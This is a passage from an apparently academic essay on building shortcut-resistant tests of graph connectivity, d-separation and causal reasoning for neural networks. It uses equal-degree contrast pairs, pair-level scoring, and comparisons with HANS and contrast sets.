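Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified all 400 non-isomorphic pairs, including 100 in which both graphs had the same degrees. But it recognised at most one of the 400 isomorphic copies in any setting, because it nearly always answered "non-isomorphic". Matching the degrees does not make the test stronger if every item with matched degrees has the same answer.

A stronger test would balance Yes and No answers within each graph size, not just over the whole test. Suppose a test has 100 graphs of five nodes, 80 of them with the answer No, and 100 graphs of 20 nodes, 80 of them with the answer Yes. Half of all the answers are Yes, but the rule "Yes if the graph has more than ten nodes" scores 80%. Balancing the answers within each size lowers that score to 50%. The answers also need to be balanced by number of edges, which helps predict the answer in most randomly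 drawn graphs.

Node degrees also give information about whether a graph is connected. *What is The Probability That A Random Graph With A Given Degree Sequence is Connected?* (2026) shows that the probability depends on how many nodes have a low degree. Drawing more random graphs preserves this correlation, and Zhang and colleagues found that removing such correlations by discarding items soon takes a lot of work. Building the items so that the correlation cannot arise takes less.

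### Difficulty measured by path length

The number of nodes is a poor measure of difficulty, because two nodes in a graph of 1,000 can share an edge. The limit of 3^L steps for an L-layer network also applies to distance rather than graph size. A test should therefore set the path length directly. In a dense graph, a rule that searches only two steps from the start is right about nearly every pair, but it wrongly answers No whenever the shortest path is ten steps.

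Questions with the answer No have no path to measure. If the tester assigns them a difficulty in some other way, the difficulty itself can become a cue, as Vompa and Tammet found in the logic puzzles. To avoid this, the tester can pair each No graph with a Yes graph that differs by one small change, and assign both the length of the path in the Yes graph.

### Equal degrees and opposite answers

Consider the question "Does s cause t?" for these two graphs:

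- s causes a. a causes t. u causes b. b causes v.
- s causes a. a causes v. u causes b. b causes t.

In the upper graph, a path leads from s through a to t, so the answer is Yes. Swapping t and v in the lower graph cuts t off from s, so the answer is No. Each node's in-degree and out-degree are unchanged, and the two texts contain the same words equally often. A rule that uses only degrees or counts must therefore give the same answer for both graphs and get exactly one right.

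The texts still differ in an unwanted way, because the exchange moves t from the second sentence to the fourth. The rule "Yes if t appears in the sentence after s" therefore gives the right answer for both. The lower graph can instead be written as "s causes a. b causes t. u causes b. a causes v.", which leaves s and t where they were. Putting the sentences of both versions in the same random order also stops the path from being laid out in neighbouring sentences.

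Another rule that still works is to ignore the direction of the arrows, because s and t are in separate pieces of the lower graph. Adding "r causes s. r causes u." to both versions joins the pieces, so s and t are connected in both when direction is ignored. The degrees still match.

| Rule | Right answers, original pair | Right answers with r added |
|---|---|---|
| Always Yes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
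| First appearance, with s and t in fixed places | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| s has an outgoing edge and t an incoming one | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Path that ignores direction | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Path that follows the arrows | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The same operation works in any directed graph. Replacing two edges x→y and z→w with x→w and z→y leaves each node with the same number of incoming and outgoing edges. On a long path, the exchange is best made in the middle. If two chains of nine edges exchange ends at the fifth edge, the four edges nearest s and the four nearest t are the same in both versions, so a rule that checks only those edges fails on one of the two.

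In a branched graph, an exchange may leave another route open or create a cycle, so a program has to search both graphs and keep only the exchanges that reverse the answer and stay within the domain.

### One hexagon and two triangles

An undirected graph of six nodes arranged in a hexagon has the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. Replacing 3–4 and 6–1 with 1–3 and 4–6 gives two separate triangles. Every node has two edges in both graphs, but a path connects nodes 1 and 4 only in the hexagon.

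Some rules that use more than degrees also fail on this pair. Suppose every node starts with the same label and repeatedly takes a new label that summarises its neighbours' labels. In both graphs, each node always has two neighbours with identical labels, so more rounds never distinguish the hexagon from the triangles. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) explains that this procedure, the 1-WL test, cannot in general tell connected graphs from disconnected ones. The same limit therefore applies to graph neural networks whose nodes have no identifiers. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) finds that these networks cannot distinguish regular graphs, in which every node has the same degree.

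If node 1 starts with a special mark, the procedure works, because the mark reaches node 4 after three rounds in the hexagon and never reaches it in the triangles. But passing a mark from neighbour to neighbour is a search, so the procedure should succeed on this pair.

A local cue remains, because a rule that answers No whenever the graph contains a triangle answers correctly for both graphs. Larger rings, like those in Abbe and colleagues' cycle task, remove that cue. Although they are hard to learn from, they can still be used in a test. The tester can also ask whether nodes 1 and 2 are connected. They are connected in both graphs, so the triangle rule gives the wrong answer for the two triangles.

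### Pairs for d-separation

The equivalent pair for d-separation uses a collider. Both graphs contain X→M←Y, and the question is whether D d-separates X and Y:

- X→M, Y→M, M→D, X→E
- X→M, Y→M, M→E, X→D

In the upper graph, D is a descendant of the collider M, so conditioning on D opens the path and makes X and Y dependent (assuming stability). The lower graph swaps D and E, which makes D a child of X alone. M then has no descendant in the conditioning set, so the path stays blocked and X and Y are separated. All the degrees are the same in both graphs.

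In the sprinkler example, X is the sprinkler, Y is rain and M is the wet pavement. In the upper graph, D could be the slippery pavement, which is evidence about both causes. In the lower graph, D could be the water bill, which is evidence about the sprinkler but not about the rain.

Three incomplete rules give "separated" for both graphs, which is correct for only one of them. The first rule ignores the conditioning set, the second checks only whether X and Y share an edge, and the third treats a collider as open only if the collider itself is in the conditioning set.

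A different pair of graphs can test whether a network checks every path. The first graph has two routes from X to Y, X→B→Y and X→C→Y, and a separate chain, U→F→V. Conditioning on B blocks the route through B but leaves the route through C open, so X and Y are dependent. The second graph replaces C→Y and F→V with C→V and F→Y. Only the blocked route through B still joins X and Y, so they are separated. A network that has learned to answer "separated" whenever some path is blocked, which is all that Vashishtha and colleagues' training chains required, gives that answer for both graphs and is wrong about the first.

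Equal-degree pairs cannot test every part of d-separation. If M has only two edges, its number of incoming edges determines whether it is a collider, so an exchange that preserves this number cannot turn a chain into a collider. Using the number in this case is part of applying the definition, not a shortcut. A test needs other items to check whether a network handles such nodes correctly.

### Varied shapes as well as lengths

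A pair made from chains can exclude only rules that fail on chains. Testing longer versions of the same shape won't exclude a rule that is exact for that shape at every length. Saparov and colleagues' star-trained network could search far ahead on stars but did badly on random graphs. A test that varied only the length of the stars would not have revealed this failure.

The test should therefore combine every path length with every shape in the domain. For path queries, the shapes should include dead ends of the same length as the true path, routes that split and merge, and cycles if the domain allows them. For d-separation, they should include several routes between the two nodes and colliders with long lines of descendants. Each combination needs its own pairs, or a particular shape can again become a cue for the answer.

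### Credit for complete sets

A network that uses a degree rule gets one member of every pair right, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Giving credit only when both answers in a pair are right distinguishes the two, because guessing then scores about 25% and the degree rule scores 0%. If a network follows paths on a share q of the pairs and uses the degree rule on the rest, its ordinary accuracy is (1 + q)/2, but its pair score is q. An accuracy of 80% would then mean that the network followed paths on only 60% of the pairs.

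The same principle applies to whole graphs. The hexagon's 15 pairs of nodes are all connected, but only 6 of the two triangles' 15 pairs are. A rule that always answers "connected" is right about 21 of the 30 pairs, or 70%, but gets only one of the two graphs entirely right. Ye and colleagues therefore score their networks by whether they get every pair in a graph right.

### Contrast sets and HANS

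Researchers in language processing developed both halves of this approach. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the right answer changed. An edit might turn "two chow dogs" in a picture's description into "two cats". The edited item keeps most of the original's accidental cues, including those nobody has noticed. Gardner and colleagues call the original and its edited versions a contrast set, and measure consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right.

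Consistency is always lower than accuracy unless the errors fall on the same sets, so a low figure alone does not reveal a shortcut. A useful comparison is the product of the two accuracies, which is the consistency to expect if errors on the original and edited items were unrelated. These are the five datasets with one edited version per original, in per cent:

| Dataset | Original test | Edited items | Product | Consistency |
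|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 79 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 77 | 78.8 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 16 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO (times and durations) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 5 | 8.0 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 30 | 17.3 |

Only the last, where the model has to decide which word a phrase belongs to, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs", is far below the product. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model mostly favours one attachment whatever the phrase contains. A degree rule behaves the same way on an equal-degree pair.

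They advise against automatic editing, because a program that reliably changes the right answer usually has to be able to solve the task already. This is a serious obstacle for language tasks, where 1,000 examples took them about a week of expert work. But ordinary search solves graph queries exactly, so a program can produce and check as many pairs as the tester wants.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a dataset that tests whether models use specific suspected rules to decide if one sentence follows from another. One suspected rule was to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the conclusion occur in the premise. This works for many ordinary examples, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply that the doctor paid the actor. The suspected rules give the right answer on only half of the 30,000 items in HANS.

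Four models that did well on a standard test were almost always right on items where shortcut rules gave the correct answer. On most of the items where those rules failed, they scored below 10%, far below chance. A score near zero is strong evidence that a model follows a specific wrong rule, and a test can provide that evidence only if it includes items on which the rule fails. Human volunteers scored 75% on items where the conclusion followed and 77% on items where it did not, so the items that contradicted the rules were not simply harder.

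The two methods complement each other because a contrast set can expose a shortcut that nobody has named, while HANS requires someone to think of the shortcut first. An equal-degree pair holds many cues fixed at once, and particular known rules are guaranteed to fail on it.

The more recent CausalFlip also pairs questions with opposite answers, but Wang and colleagues can score only single questions, because the other half of each pair is in the training data. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edits logic problems in ways that should not change the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, but it can stay level while individual answers change in both directions, so the study also reports a flip rate, or how often answers change. A graph test could include the same control by swapping two edges that are irrelevant to the question. If a network changes its answer after these swaps as often as it does on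 the real pairs, its changes on the real pairs are not evidence that it uses the path.

### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose a network makes no errors on n independent random items. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model makes no errors on n test items, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 items and 0.1% for 3,000. The same formula limits accuracy when a model gets every item wrong. Thushalika and colleagues report zero correct answers out of 400, with an upper limit of 1.0%, whereas the formula gives 0.75%. Their limit is higher mainly because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end.

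The test items have to be independent. The two members of a pair count as one item, and so do renamed copies of a single graph if the network treats all names alike.

The bound also applies only to problems drawn the same way as the test problems. Under uniform sampling, over 99.99% of Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles would have the maximum size. A network that solved every puzzle of that size but failed on every smaller one would still have at least a 74% chance of solving 3,000 sampled puzzles without an error. The 0.1% bound would be correct for uniformly sampled puzzles, but it would not limit the error rate on the smaller ones.

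Testing each combination of length and shape separately avoids this but requires more pairs. Five lengths and six shapes give 30 combinations, which at 300 pairs each takes 9,000 pairs. For 95% confidence that all 30 bounds hold together, the 3 in the formula has to rise to about 6.4, so a bound of 1% requires 640 pairs per combination. These bounds still don't cover any shape the tester left out. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which can show that a model is wrong near a test item but cannot confirm that it is right everywhere near it.

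### Correct methods that fail, and tests that leak

A network may also fail because it learned a correct procedure that stops working beyond a certain depth. Pair credit then falls to zero, as it does for a degree rule, but a network that cannot search far enough finds no path in either graph and answers No to both, while the degree rule answers Yes to both. The tester should therefore report wrong Yes and wrong No answers separately for each path length. A network that gets both graphs right up to nine steps and answers No to everything beyond has learned a structural solution that works only for shorter paths.

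Publishing a test weakens it, because developers can train on it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items built like those in HANS to the training data, about 8% of its original size, and most of the models did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had merely memorised the sentence patterns, the researchers repeated the training with some patterns withheld. BERT did well on certain withheld patterns but scored 0% on passive sentences whose conclusion followed. The training data still included passive sentences whose conclusion did not follow, so BERT had probably learned to associate the passive with "does not follow".

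Training on equal-degree pairs can be legitimate. Vompa and Tammet's edited puzzles were similar and helped produce a network that generalised. But a network trained on pairs from a published program may learn some regularity of that program, which fresh graphs from the same program would not reveal. The tester needs to keep some graph shapes out of training entirely, or write a new generator after training. Geirhos and colleagues also expect tests to need replacement. They cite the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language puzzles that was meant to exclude shortcuts but contained more of them than its designers had foreseen.

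### What internal evidence adds

A finite test can't cover a large domain, but understanding a network's mechanism can help predict how it will handle untested problems. The reachability circuit described by He and colleagues scored 100% on its test, but its formula implied that it would fail on graphs with large edge weights. The weights of Ye and colleagues' simplified networks divide into a part that follows edges and a part that uses degrees. A large degree part is a warning even if it causes no errors on the test graphs.

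Equal-degree pairs are also convenient for activation patching, since the two inputs differ by a single exchange of edges. If a network follows the path, copying the values that represent the exchanged edges from the Yes run into the No run should change the answer to Yes. Copying values that represent only the degrees should change nothing, because they are the same in both runs. Patching can locate the deciding information, but several circuits may pass the same patching test. It is therefore most useful to combine patching with a test of the network on a graph where the proposed mechanism should fail.

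### From graph queries to causal reasoning

Every problem in the tests described so far supplies the finished graph, so a network could pass them all without being able to infer what causes what. Deshmukh and Gupta leave interventions and counterfactuals (questions about what would have happened otherwise) to future work. A test of causal reasoning would have to withhold the graph and supply evidence from which to infer it.

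Suppose X and Y are each 1 half of the time and have the same value 80% of the time. At least three explanations fit. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or an unseen variable U may cause both, for example if X always equals U and Y equals U 80% of the time. Only interventions distinguish them:

| Explanation | Y is 1 when X is seen to be 1 | Y is 1 after setting X to 1 | X is 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
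| X causes Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| U causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The paired design also works for causal questions. Two problems can give the same observations and differ only in the result of one experiment, such as whether Y was 1 in 80% or 50% of cases after researchers set X to 1. The two problems then have opposite answers to "Does X cause Y?", so a solver that relies only on the correlation gets just one of them right.

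Unseen variables also require a third answer besides Yes and No, which is that the evidence does not settle the question. In a path query, the list of edges is complete, so if there is no path, the answer is No. Here, if the only experiment is on X and Y stays at 50%, the evidence rules out an effect of X on Y but does not show whether Y causes X or an unseen variable U causes both. The right answer to "Does Y cause X?" is then the third one, and the test must include enough such cases to catch a solver that always answers Yes or No.

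Some problems would need to specify the strength of each effect as well as the arrows in the graph. In Hesslow's example, birth control pills have two opposing effects on the risk of thrombosis, and whether they change the overall risk depends on how strong each effect is, which a path query never uses.
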